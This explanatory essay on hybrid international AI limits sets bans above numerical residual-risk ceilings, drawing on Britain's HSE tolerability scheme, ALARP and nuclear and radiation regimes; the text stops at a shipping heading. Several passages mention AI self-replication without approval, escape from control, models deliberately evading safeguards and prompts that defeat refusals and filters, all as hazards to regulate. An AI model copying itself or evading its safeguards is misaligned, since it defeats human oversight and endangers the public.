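# Hybrid international limits on AI risk: prohibitions above, quantified residual risk below

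## What a hybrid limit is and why one would be wanted

A hybrid limit on artificial intelligence is a rule with two tiers. The upper tier prohibits building or running certain systems, abilities or uses, whatever their benefits. The lower tier permits everything else as long as the risk that remains after safeguards stays under a stated number. The design borrows from industrial safety regulation, above all in Britain, where the regulator separates intolerable from tolerable risk. Proponents usually want such limits on AI to be international, because a company or state that binds itself alone may fall behind the others. In a Newsweek opinion article, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argued that voluntary limits reward those who ignore them.

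A small invented regime shows the parts. Suppose that a group of states agrees on three rules:

1. Nobody may build or run an AI system that can copy itself to other computers without human approval.
2. For every other system, the chance that it contributes to an event killing 1,000 people or more must stay below 1 in 1,000 per year, counting the safeguards in place.
3. If a model can guide someone without training in biology through the making of a dangerous pathogen, its developer must secure the model's files against theft and block such requests before release.

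A developer with a new model begins with the first rule. If tests show that the model can copy itself, it is prohibited, even if it would speed up medical research or is unlikely to escape. If the model cannot copy itself but has the ability described in the third rule, the developer must put two safeguards in place. It must also satisfy the second rule, so its analysts estimate that without safeguards the model would contribute to a disaster of that size with a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and that the safeguards would stop 95% of those cases. The remaining risk is 1 in 2,000 per year, half the permitted level, so the developer can release the model. If the safeguards stopped only 80% of cases, the remaining risk would be 1 in 500 per year, and the developer would have to add protection or withhold the model.

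### What each part measures

In this field, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. In the example, safeguards reduce the likelihood from 1 in 100 per year to 1 in 2,000. A risk ceiling is the highest combination of likelihood and severity that a regulator will tolerate. Applying a ceiling requires a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an ability leads to harm, with a probability for each step where possible.

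A prohibition, which campaigners call a red line, requires only a description of what is forbidden and a way to tell whether a given system fits that description.

Koessler (2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds and compute thresholds, two substitutes that are easier to measure. A capability threshold, or capability tripwire, is an ability that triggers a duty, as in the third rule above. It is measured by performance in a test, which can mislead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Results also change with the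 wording of the prompts.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It measures risk only indirectly, because more training computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can pose more risk. Compute thresholds are practical because computing hardware is physical, comes from a concentrated supply chain and is hard to hide. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use a compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. The figures they list for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Under the proposals, thresholds would also be revised regularly, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation.

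A compute threshold can be used in either tier. A developer might have to undergo an audit if a training run exceeds one threshold, and the run might be illegal if it exceeds a higher one.

### Bans alone

Under a pure ban, an inspector answers a yes-or-no question. Nobody has to agree on a probability, and no government can reopen the matter by pointing to the benefits. These advantages matter a good deal among states that distrust one another. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI behaviours and uses. It presents a common set of red lines as a minimum standard in a race that rewards speed over safety.

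The drawback of a ban is that it ignores degree. It treats a system that barely meets the description the same as one that far exceeds it, and a system that falls just short is lawful, with no duty of care. Under the first rule alone, a model that can manage nine of the ten steps towards copying itself would need no safeguards. Some bans are also less clear than they look. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, but the same post gives "power-seeking" as a harder case, because a system that acquires extra computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not count. The post suggests defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

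Proving compliance also involves probability. The post puts the burden of proof on developers and concedes that those who build today's large language models probably could not meet it. The models' internal workings are opaque, and users deliberately look for prompts that defeat the safeguards. No test covers every input, so a regulator must still decide how much confidence is enough. Even if its text contains no number, a ban of this kind on a system's behaviour therefore depends on a judgement of likelihood, much more than a ban on an observable act such as a training run above a certain size.

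### A ceiling alone

A pure ceiling is consistent across causes. If a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster of a given size, that limit applies whether the cause is a pathogen, a cyberattack or a system that has escaped control. Developers can choose the cheapest safeguards that bring them under it. In a paper on risk tiers, the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford (AIGI, 2025) recommended quantitative modelling for a related reason. A risk model shows what danger a system poses, whereas a capability test shows only that a harmful ability exists. The model also shows whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood of harm or its severity.

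Residual risk is hard to estimate. In the invented regime, release depended on whether the safeguards stop 95% or 80% of cases, and nobody can measure that figure directly. AIGI accepts that the error bars for some AI risks are unacceptably large. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, met the same problem when asking how states could decide to loosen a cap on training compute. One option was to have a council of experts estimate the likelihood of catastrophe, for instance of human extinction over 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke expects that this would make states less likely to join, because they might disagree with the council and would see that possibility as a limit on their sovereignty. They may weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious than it is. Finke also expects companies with money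 at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty contains, regardless of its purpose. A risk ceiling would face that pressure every time a developer wanted to release a model, since the developer gains from a low estimate.

Some people would object to a ceiling on risk even if the estimates were perfect, because it still permits some risk. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A society may accept those odds for a severe industrial accident in return for what the industry produces, but many people would refuse the same odds of human extinction whatever the benefit.

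### What the combination is for

A hybrid limit would set numerical risk limits for hazards that analysts can model, and ban activities whose hazards they cannot model or whose risks people refuse to accept in exchange for the benefits. AIGI recommends quantitative estimates where modelling is possible, and systematic work with scenarios where the uncertainty is too great. A hybrid limit would go further by making some of what falls into the second group illegal.

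How long a ban should last depends on which of the two grounds it rests on. A ban that rests on ignorance ought to lapse once someone can estimate the risk and show that it is low. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal of this type by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, which would prohibit the most dangerous development only until "adequate safety and control mechanisms" exist. A ban that rests on refusal has no such end point. Finke notes that some authors would never allow certain levels of AI capability, which implies a treaty with no clause for relaxing the ban. Negotiators may agree on the wording of a prohibition but disagree about which kind it is, and the disagreement would surface when one of them asked to lift it.

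Combining prohibitions with a risk ceiling limits what a wrong risk estimate can let through, though it does not make the estimates in the lower tier more accurate. A wrong estimate could still allow a system that is more dangerous than the ceiling permits, but not one on the banned list. The combination also gives developers a strong incentive to keep their systems off that list. Whoever drafts the prohibitions has to expect a developer whose system is close to a banned description to argue that it belongs in the lower tier, where it could be permitted with safeguards.

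### A number or a category at the top

Two designs with similar names define the top tier differently. The first design uses a number, so that any activity whose risk exceeds, say, 1 in 1,000 per year is intolerable, and activities below that figure face lighter duties. The British scheme has broadly this form, and Koessler describes stacked risk thresholds for AI with a numerical "unacceptable" level at the top. The second design uses a category, so that a system is banned because of what it is or does, regardless of its estimated risk.

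A hybrid limit in the strict sense has a categorical top tier, while a scheme with numbers in both tiers is a risk ceiling with more than one level. Under a numerical top tier, a safeguard that cuts a system's risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000 takes the system out of the intolerable range and makes it lawful, whereas under a categorical one the system stays banned. With numbers in both tiers, a single bad estimate can also move a system from forbidden to permitted. A categorical top tier avoids that mistake, but if the category is drawn in the wrong place, it goes on forbidding harmless systems until the parties amend it.

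The usual terms blur the difference between a prohibition and a risk threshold. The tier of the EU AI Act that commentators call "unacceptable risk" is a list of banned practices, such as public social scoring, although the name suggests a quantity. Koessler points out that the Act's tiers are not risk thresholds. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, uses the phrase "technical 'red lines' or 'risk thresholds'", as if the two were interchangeable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, treats intolerable-risk thresholds and red lines under one heading, which also covers the Seoul commitments of 2024. Developers may cross the Seoul thresholds if they have effective mitigations, so these thresholds are tripwires, and calling them red lines overstates how strict they are.

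### How much of this exists

Outright bans and numerical ceilings on residual risk exist in separate texts, but no complete draft of an AI treaty appears to combine them by placing bans above such a ceiling.

Most drafts that prohibit a top tier of AI define it by the computation used in training. A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would forbid everyone from training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also restricts training by compute. It describes limits on a model's abilities as preferable, but accepts that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. The *Summary* of that draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes one set of thresholds for both monitoring and prohibition.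 These thresholds create two tiers but put no figure on the harm that a permitted model may cause. The compute thresholds are also provisional, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls many of its own numbers guesses.

The Cass-Beggs proposal comes closer because it defines its tiers by risk. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls were available. But the tolerable level is qualitative, so a developer could not calculate whether a system met it. The EU AI Act also combines bans with a requirement that the residual risk of certain permitted systems be acceptable, but it does not define "acceptable" numerically.

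Industry proposals have so far focused on tripwires. In November 2026 OpenAI called for common limits on capability, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*. Such limits could rise as safety systems improve. The numerical ceiling is the least developed part of a hybrid limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes existing threshold definitions as largely qualitative or tied to capabilities, and gives "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon as an example. The phrase identifies the right danger, but two regulators could interpret it differently and neither could show the other was wrong.

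## The British scheme of intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

British regulators have published numerical limits on industrial risk since 1988. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable (often called intolerable), tolerable and broadly acceptable. It developed the scheme for nuclear power stations and later extended it to every hazard it regulates.

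### From Sizewell B to a general framework

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to individuals and to society from such stations. He argued that evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form a view. Until then, the size of industrial risks had been largely a matter for experts. Many of them thought the figures too uncertain for most people to grasp, and some said openly that a public discussion would only provoke objections.

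HSE responded in February 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. A second public inquiry, into a reactor planned at Hinkley Point in Somerset, examined the paper closely and broadly accepted it, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992. In the paper, HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, and expect someone to keep it under control and reduce it further where possible. HSE added that the people who bear a risk, not experts alone, should decide whether it is tolerable.

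Regulators of other major industrial hazards were adopting the approach by 1992. After a consultation that drew more than 150 responses, HSE set out a general version in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

### Three regions and three criteria

HSE draws the scheme as a triangle in which risk increases from bottom to top. It rules out an activity in the unacceptable region at the top, whatever the benefits, unless the operator can modify the activity to reduce the risk or there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it. In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk to secure benefits such as jobs or electricity. The operator must assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and review it from time to time. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those people regard as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for further reductions.

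Where an activity falls depends on the risk to each individual and the concern it causes in society. Societal concern can outweigh a low individual risk. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that offer adventure activities to young people. The historic death rate was low, and regulators normally reserve licensing for far more dangerous work, such as making explosives. But the public expected a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of young people.

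The regions combine three ways of deciding how much safety is enough. HSE found that regulators generally use one of them or a mixture:

- An equity criterion gives every person an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which usually becomes a maximum permitted risk. Used alone, it can push regulators into decisions based on unrealistic worst cases.
- A utility criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, usually in money. It sets no maximum, so a sufficiently valuable activity could impose any level of risk.
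- A technology criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances. HSE's example of its weakness is a furniture maker who would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory.

HSE's scheme applies equity in the top region and mainly utility in the middle and lower regions, with good technology supplementing both throughout. Because utility applies below the limit, an operator cannot stop reducing risk merely because it has met the limit. Under the same rule, a developer in the invented AI regime whose model was under the ceiling would still have to show, before releasing it, that further safeguards would cost grossly more than they were worth.

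### The numbers

HSE has published numerical boundaries only for the risk of death.

| Measure | Boundary per year | What lies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
| Death of an individual member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Death of any individual, worker or public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable; below it, broadly acceptable |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

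The limit for workers is the risk HSE considers just tolerable for a large group over much of a working life. The stricter limit for the public applies where others impose a risk on people "in the wider interest of society". A risk of death of 1 in a million per year is close to the risk from electricity. HSE compared the 1 in a million figure with a background risk of death from all causes of about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

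The limit on large accidents came from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE had studied the risk that industrial installations there posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE used that judgement to set a limit for other sites. No government has made a comparable decision about an AI system, so anyone proposing a similar limit for AI would need another basis for the number.

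The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a separate body since 2014, is now responsible for nuclear safety. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes how ONR translated the three regions into nine numerical targets. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. ONR generally expects a new facility to at least meet the levels, and to aim for the objectives where reasonably practicable. Its target for major accidents covers those that could cause 100 or more deaths, immediately or later. ONR also uses the one-in-a-million figure to decide when a company's responsibility for a nuclear site can end. The most exposed person's yearly risk of death from the remaining radioactivity must be below that figure.

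### How an ALARP test works

The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable takes its meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. The court considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if this sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

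Suppose that an accident at a chemical plant could kill 50 people in the housing estate next door. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000 per year, half of HSE's limit, so the plant is in the tolerable region. A new containment system would reduce the chance to 1 in 50,000 per year for the 20 years that the plant has left to run. The number of deaths it would prevent, on average, is:

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × 20 = 0.08

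In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which makes the benefit £80,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system if it cost more than that. If the regulator considers costs grossly disproportionate only when they exceed ten times the benefit, the operator must install the system unless it costs more than £800,000.

The £1 million represents what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of a life. HSE explained that if a reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the risk of death is worth about £10 to an average person, then 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

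HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross. Its rules of thumb come from evidence that John Locke, its former director general, gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, Locke suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is higher. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* tells inspectors that a factor of more than 10 is "unlikely". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, covered sites with major accident hazards. It gave 10 only as a suggested upper value and said that how the factor changes with risk was "still unclear".

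A factor of 10 is therefore defensible for the plant in the example, though at the top of the range, because the risk falls on the public and is fairly close to the limit. With a factor of 2, the operator would have to spend up to £160,000. If all 50 potential victims were employees, a factor of 3 would require up to £240,000. Whether a containment system costing £500,000 is compulsory therefore depends on the choice of factor, on which no court has given authoritative guidance.

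HSE's checklist contains a similar calculation for an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less severely. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected harm is only £9,283, so even with a factor of 10 the company would not have to spend more than about £93,000 to eliminate the danger. If an accident is rare enough, its cost multiplied by its probability is small, however terrible the accident would be.

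The inputs are uncertain too, and HSE notes that some may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the operator has already used the most cautious value, it cannot refuse a measure just because the cost exceeds the calculated maximum by less than that factor. If the uncertainty is threefold, the operator in the example would have a convincing case against the containment system only if the system cost more than about £2.4 million.

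Most operators never do a cost-benefit calculation. They follow "relevant good practice", meaning controls that the regulator already recognises as sufficient in similar circumstances. ONR describes the test as mainly qualitative and reduces it to asking what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. Regulators disregard the operator's ability to pay, and the operator cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to justify an intolerable risk.

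### Exceptions, enforcement and actual bans

HSE did not define the "exceptional reasons" that allow an activity to continue in the top region. Its clearest example of flexibility is a rescue, in which the emergency services may briefly run an otherwise intolerable risk to save lives. ONR's example is a store of nuclear material that would remain dangerous even if the operator stopped work. ONR allows an operator to continue above a Basic Safety Level only if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term, and it asks for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible.

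In both examples, refusing the exception could leave people in greater danger. A government that wanted an exception for an AI system would probably give a different reason, such as national security or fear that a rival will build it first. ONR regards "defence of the realm" as outside its authority. If an international agreement copied the British clause without specifying who may invoke it and on what grounds, each state could excuse itself. A safer version would require a state to show that stopping the activity would be more dangerous than continuing it.

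The numerical limits affect few decisions. HSE wrote that they "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, 1 in 14,600 in mining and 1 in 21,400 in construction, all far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. Activities with individual risks near the limit tend to cause public concern, which often matters more to the decision. HSE described its figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, and noted that it derived the limits for individuals from the activities that are hardest to control. The safety record of British industry is therefore weak evidence of whether a numerical ceiling would work for developers operating close to it.

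The limits also have less legal force than the word "intolerable" suggests. ONR explains that the law requires operators to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but not to make it tolerable. Tolerability is mostly a policy for deciding where inspectors focus their attention. The only Basic Safety Levels that are legal limits are those taken from radiation regulations. An operator can therefore comply with the ALARP duty and still run an unacceptable risk, or break the law while running a very small one.

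Enforcement was weakest for accidents with many victims. In its withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE said its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". It asked companies to adopt cheap measures voluntarily in the short term and hoped for larger improvements when old plants were replaced. The 50-death criterion is the part of the scheme closest to what an AI agreement would need, and HSE had little experience enforcing it.

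British safety law includes some outright bans that do not depend on an inspector's calculation. Regulations made in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises readily, which makes exposure very difficult to control. Other rules prohibited pottery glazes high in soluble lead and barred people under 18 from certain work with lead. Each ban names a substance or an activity, so it resembles the categorical top tier of a hybrid limit more closely than HSE's triangle does. HSE said such bans were rare because technology can control most risks and stricter regulation can often calm public concern. It also supported keeping the bans on 2-naphthylamine and lead glazes because industry had alternatives, so the effort needed to control the risks would be disproportionate. A ban on an AI capability with no substitute would be harder to defend on that basis.

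### Misuse and review

Companies can satisfy the wording of a risk limit without making anyone safer. HSE gave the example of an employer who regularly dismisses and replaces workers so that nobody is exposed to a hazard for long. Each worker's risk looks low, although the job is as dangerous as before. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. It also tells inspectors to look for inflated costs, such as the cost of a luxury version of a safety measure where a standard one would do. ONR warns that meeting a Basic Safety Objective does not give an operator a "green light" to stop looking for improvements.

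The written arguments behind these judgements, known as safety cases, also have critics. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on AI safety cases, recalls the complaint of "paper safety", which is that a safety case done badly becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision already taken. The paper warns that AI developers could make the same mistake, since many AI safety cases concentrate on tests before release and pay little attention to decisions made during development.

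There has also been pressure to clarify the ALARP test. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation* lists refining the guidance on gross disproportion, alongside better knowledge of the costs that ONR's decisions impose. In June 2025 HSE reported that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors. It was also preparing to republish the three-region framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

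### Extending the scheme to AI

To apply HSE's 50-death limit to larger disasters, an analyst has to decide how quickly the tolerable frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. In its guidance for major-hazard sites, HSE assumed inverse proportion, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The highest tolerable frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people is then:

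F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year

For 1,000 deaths the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times stricter than the ceiling in the invented AI regime. For a million deaths it is 1 in 100 million per year. For the deaths of all humans, about 8.2 billion people, it is about 1.2 in a trillion per year, or once in 820 billion years, which is roughly 60 times the age of the universe.

No evidence could show that an AI system meets such a limit. If an event has not occurred in N years, the usual statistical rule supports 95% confidence only that its yearly frequency is below 3/N. Confirming a yearly limit of 1.2 in a trillion would therefore take about 2.5 trillion years without an extinction. Engineers sometimes combine the known failure rates of components to estimate the frequency of accidents they have never seen. HSE cautioned that such estimates may be little more than a complex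 set of expert judgements. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, and the chance of an error in the analyst's understanding would be far higher than 1 in a trillion.

HSE intended its criterion for a single major industrial activity, such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location. It warned that the criterion might not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A limit for each site also leaves the total risk uncapped. If 100 AI models each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. A limit that falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths may also be too lenient. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and a limit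 that reflected this aversion would fall faster as deaths rose.

The individual limits would allow a much higher risk of extinction. If everyone dies in the same event, each person's risk of death from it equals the probability of the event. HSE's limit for a member of the public would therefore allow a probability of human extinction of up to 1 in 10,000 per year, about 80 million times as high as the extrapolated limit for society. Because both figures come from the same scheme, an AI agreement that referred only to "HSE's limits" would let a developer choose the less strict one.

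In paragraph 120 of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE stated that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". Read literally, this would place a system capable of causing extinction in the top region without any estimate of probability. HSE's procedure for uncertainty supports this reading. When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and considers only the consequences.

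The passage is a weaker precedent than it sounds. HSE offered it as an objection to relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, and none of the bans described above rests only on extreme consequences. Britain also licenses nuclear power stations, whose worst accidents could kill a great many people, because it judges those accidents sufficiently unlikely. Paragraph 120 supports the idea that severity can justify a prohibition by itself, but HSE did not say how severe a consequence must be or how plausible the route to it. Without a plausibility test, a regulator could ban almost any technology by imagining how it might lead to catastrophe.

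The scheme is also hard to apply to deliberate attacks. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, because the planned actions of an "intelligent adversary" do not lend themselves to numerical estimation. It instead assesses threats, vulnerable targets and possible consequences qualitatively. Some of the gravest AI hazards also involve an intelligent adversary, such as a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen, or a model that deliberately evades its safeguards. British practice offers little support for setting a precise numerical limit on these risks.

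Feakins and colleagues are more hopeful about the transfer. They acknowledge that a conventional risk assessment would appear to assign infinite severity to a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. But they argue that the ALARP principle eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the system once reducing the risk further would take grossly disproportionate effort.

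Gross disproportion itself depends on the severity of the harm. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability justifies unlimited spending. Giving the harm a finite value makes the test usable but very sensitive to tiny probabilities. At £1 million per death, the loss of 8.2 billion people would be worth £8.2 quadrillion. A safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £8.2 billion, and a disproportion factor of 10 would require the developer to spend up to £82 billion on it. If the true reduction were one in a billion, the maximum would be £82 million. Nobody can measure the difference between those two reductions. HSE adopted the £1 million figure to represent what individuals will pay for small changes in their own risk, so applying it to extinction also takes it far beyond its purpose.

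The argument is stronger if developers apply ALARP qualitatively, as ONR prefers. A regulator can ask what other safeguards exist and why the developer has not adopted them, without knowing the absolute probability of a catastrophe. These questions would expose a developer who had neglected a cheap and effective safeguard. The approach would work less well for frontier AI, because ONR treats good practice as only a starting point for novel hazards, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI still lacks the established standards that other industries have.

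Even then, a developer applying ALARP would learn only which safeguards to add. An operator can take every reasonable precaution and still run an unacceptable risk, so someone must decide separately whether to permit the activity. In 1988 HSE held that this decision belongs to the people who bear the risk. If an AI system could endanger everyone, most of those people would live outside the country that licensed it.

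## Treaties and laws that already join bans to limits

Britain's limits on industrial risk bind only operators in Britain. States have agreed on common rules for some hazards that concern many countries, and these rules combine bans with limits in different ways. The table compares five such regimes with one that states are still negotiating.

| Regime | What it bans | What it measures below the ban | Who checks | Main exceptions |
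|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection | Uses that do more harm than good | Dose to each person | National regulators | Patients, rescue workers |
| Nuclear plant design | Designs that leave a real possibility of a large or early release | Frequency of core damage and releases | National regulators | Older plants |
| Ship safety | Nothing directly; an "intolerable" band guides rule-makers | Risk of death, cost per death prevented | Expert group for the studies, national inspectors for ships | Warships |
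| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Quantity of listed chemicals | International inspectors | Research, medicine, protection, policing |
| EU AI Act | Listed practices | Residual risk, without a number | Developers, then national authorities | Military use, some police use |
| Autonomous weapons (proposed) | Weapons that target people or act unpredictably | Targets, area and duration of use | Not agreed | Not agreed |

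### Radiation protection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued its current basic safety standards for radiation in 2014 with the World Health Organization and other bodies. Under these standards, a government may authorise a use of radiation only if it does more good than harm. The IAEA's *Justification of Practices Including Non Medical Human Imaging*, a guide to this rule, quotes the duty to ensure that "only justified practices are authorized". For example, many regulators allow smoke detectors that contain a little radioactive americium, because the benefit of early fire warning far outweighs the harm from the tiny dose.

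A large enough benefit can therefore justify almost any use, but the standards treat a few uses as unjustified whatever their benefit, including the frivolous addition of radioactive material to toys or jewellery and X-ray imaging of people for art or publicity. A manufacturer cannot justify a radioactive toy by showing that the dose is negligible.

For justified uses, the standards limit the dose each person receives. They measure dose in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the amount of radiation the body absorbs and the damage that radiation does to the tissues it reaches. A member of the public may receive up to 1 mSv per year from regulated sources. A worker may receive up to an average of 20 mSv per year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

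The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations the IAEA follows, puts the added risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% for a dose of 1,000 mSv. It assumes that smaller doses carry proportionally smaller risks. The risk from a year at the workers' average limit is then:

(20/1,000) × 0.05 = 0.001

This is 1 in 1,000, the same as HSE's limit for workers. At 1 mSv the risk is 1 in 20,000, half of HSE's limit for the public. An inspector can check the dose from a badge on the worker's clothing, without repeating the calculation. Dose is a substitute for risk, as training compute is for AI, but scientists have an approximate formula for converting a dose into a chance of death and none for converting floating-point operations into a chance of catastrophe.

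Operators must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, which is radiation protection's version of ALARP. They and their regulators set a lower constraint for each source, because one person may live near several. If three plants may each expose a neighbour to at most 0.3 mSv per year, someone who lives near all three receives less than 1 mSv per year from them. An AI agreement could divide a global ceiling among developers in the same way, if someone could estimate each developer's share.

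The limits can change with the evidence. A March 2011 draft of the IAEA's standards, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources*, left the dose limit for the lens of the eye undecided. Research had shown that cataracts form at lower doses than scientists had believed, and the final text cut the workers' limit for the lens from 150 to 20 mSv per year.

Dose limits do not apply to patients. As the IAEA's *Justification and optimization* explains, a patient must receive whatever dose the diagnosis or treatment requires, though the limits still protect the medical staff. Emergency workers may volunteer for higher doses to save lives. National regulators enforce these rules, and the IAEA sends review teams only to countries that invite them. The IAEA's standards bind a state only in work the agency assists, unless the state adopts them into law, as many have.

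### "Practical elimination" of the worst reactor accidents

The IAEA sets a stricter requirement for nuclear power plants, whose design must ensure that an early or large release of radioactive material is "practically eliminated". A release is early if people nearby could not shelter or leave in time, and large if protective measures confined to a limited area and period would not be enough. French and German authorities developed the idea in the 1990s for a new generation of reactors, and the IAEA later extended it to other designs.

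A designer can satisfy the demand for elimination by showing either that an accident is physically impossible or that it is extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence", according to *Practical elimination of accident situations for water cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020) from IRSN, France's former institute for nuclear safety. The second option allows for probability, which a literal reading of "elimination" would rule out.

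A designer may need both arguments for the pool where a plant stores used fuel. If the water drained away, the fuel could overheat and release radioactive material. IAEA guidance therefore lists serious damage to fuel in the pool among the accidents that designers must practically eliminate. For the reactor core, designers must instead assume that a meltdown could happen and build a containment that would withstand it. A designer can put every pipe opening in the pool above the top of the fuel, so that a broken pipe cannot uncover the fuel. An earthquake could still crack the pool, so the designer also has to show that a crack large enough to uncover the fuel is extremely unlikely.

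The probabilities come from models of how a plant fails. The typical target for new plants is less than one case of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years, according to the IAEA. If the containment failed early in one of every 100 such cases, an early release would occur once in 10 million reactor-years, or about once in 25,000 years across a world fleet of 400 reactors.

Technical guidelines that French and German experts adopted in 2000 rejected any general cut-off probability below which an accident would count as eliminated. They required a separate argument for each type of accident, with allowance for poorly understood physics. Accident probabilities are easy to get wrong. If two cooling pumps each independently fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. If both also depend on a power supply that fails once in 10,000 demands, they fail together about 100 times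 as often. The IAEA therefore expects designers to look for shared causes of failure and to support reliability claims with relevant test data and operating experience.

AI developers who rely on several safeguards face the same difficulty. A model may be trained to refuse dangerous requests, for example, while a separate filter blocks dangerous answers. Multiplying the two failure rates understates the risk if prompts that defeat the training also tend to defeat the filter.

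National regulators check the argument before they license a plant. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments also review one another's reports every three years, but no international inspector can close a reactor. The main exception is for existing plants, which the IAEA accepts may be unable to meet every requirement. It expects their operators to make reasonably practicable improvements. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to strengthen the rules on preventing and containing radioactive releases. The parties failed to reach consensus in 2015 and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

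### Risk bands for shipping

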